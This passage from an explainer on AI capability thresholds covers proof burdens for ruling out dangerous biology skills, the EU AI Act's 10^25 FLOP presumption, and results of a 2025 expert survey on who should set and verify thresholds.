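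Under this approach, stricter safeguards can block legitimate work in biology, and a developer can never fully prove that a skill is absent. If any conceivable doubt counted as "cannot rule out", every capable model would be above the threshold and the test would no longer distinguish between them. A developer therefore needs to state in advance what evidence would rule the skill out, such as experts failing at the task with a fixed amount of time, good tools and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

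The AI Act uses a second compute threshold to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer takes on extra duties to assess and reduce risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. The extra duties stop applying only if the Commission accepts the developer's argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must then justify the designation.

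The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the minimum rises as the best models improve, and a model could fall below it without losing any skill. A moving minimum suits a law concerned with risks that only the leading models pose. It would be a poor way to decide whether a model can help make a known pathogen, because that skill is just as dangerous when other models have it too.

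### Who should set the threshold

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements about such thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
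| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts' main worry was that the people setting a threshold might have a stake in the result. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56), and preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies (0.79) as verifiers.

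They were less sure what should follow from a result. They agreed that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21), and that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Their average response was exactly 0 on whether a company should be strictly barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold.

Participants from the private sector were more doubtful about outside scrutiny than other participants. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for the others. They also leaned slightly against using training compute to select systems for closer examination (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79).

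Schuett and colleagues caution that they never directly asked respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they are. More than half of the 379 invited experts did not take part. Besides the survey averages, another reason for outside involvement is that a company that both sets and applies a threshold for its own model can change the pass mark, the test or the evidence it requires after seeing the results. Outsiders can detect this only if the company published all three beforehand.
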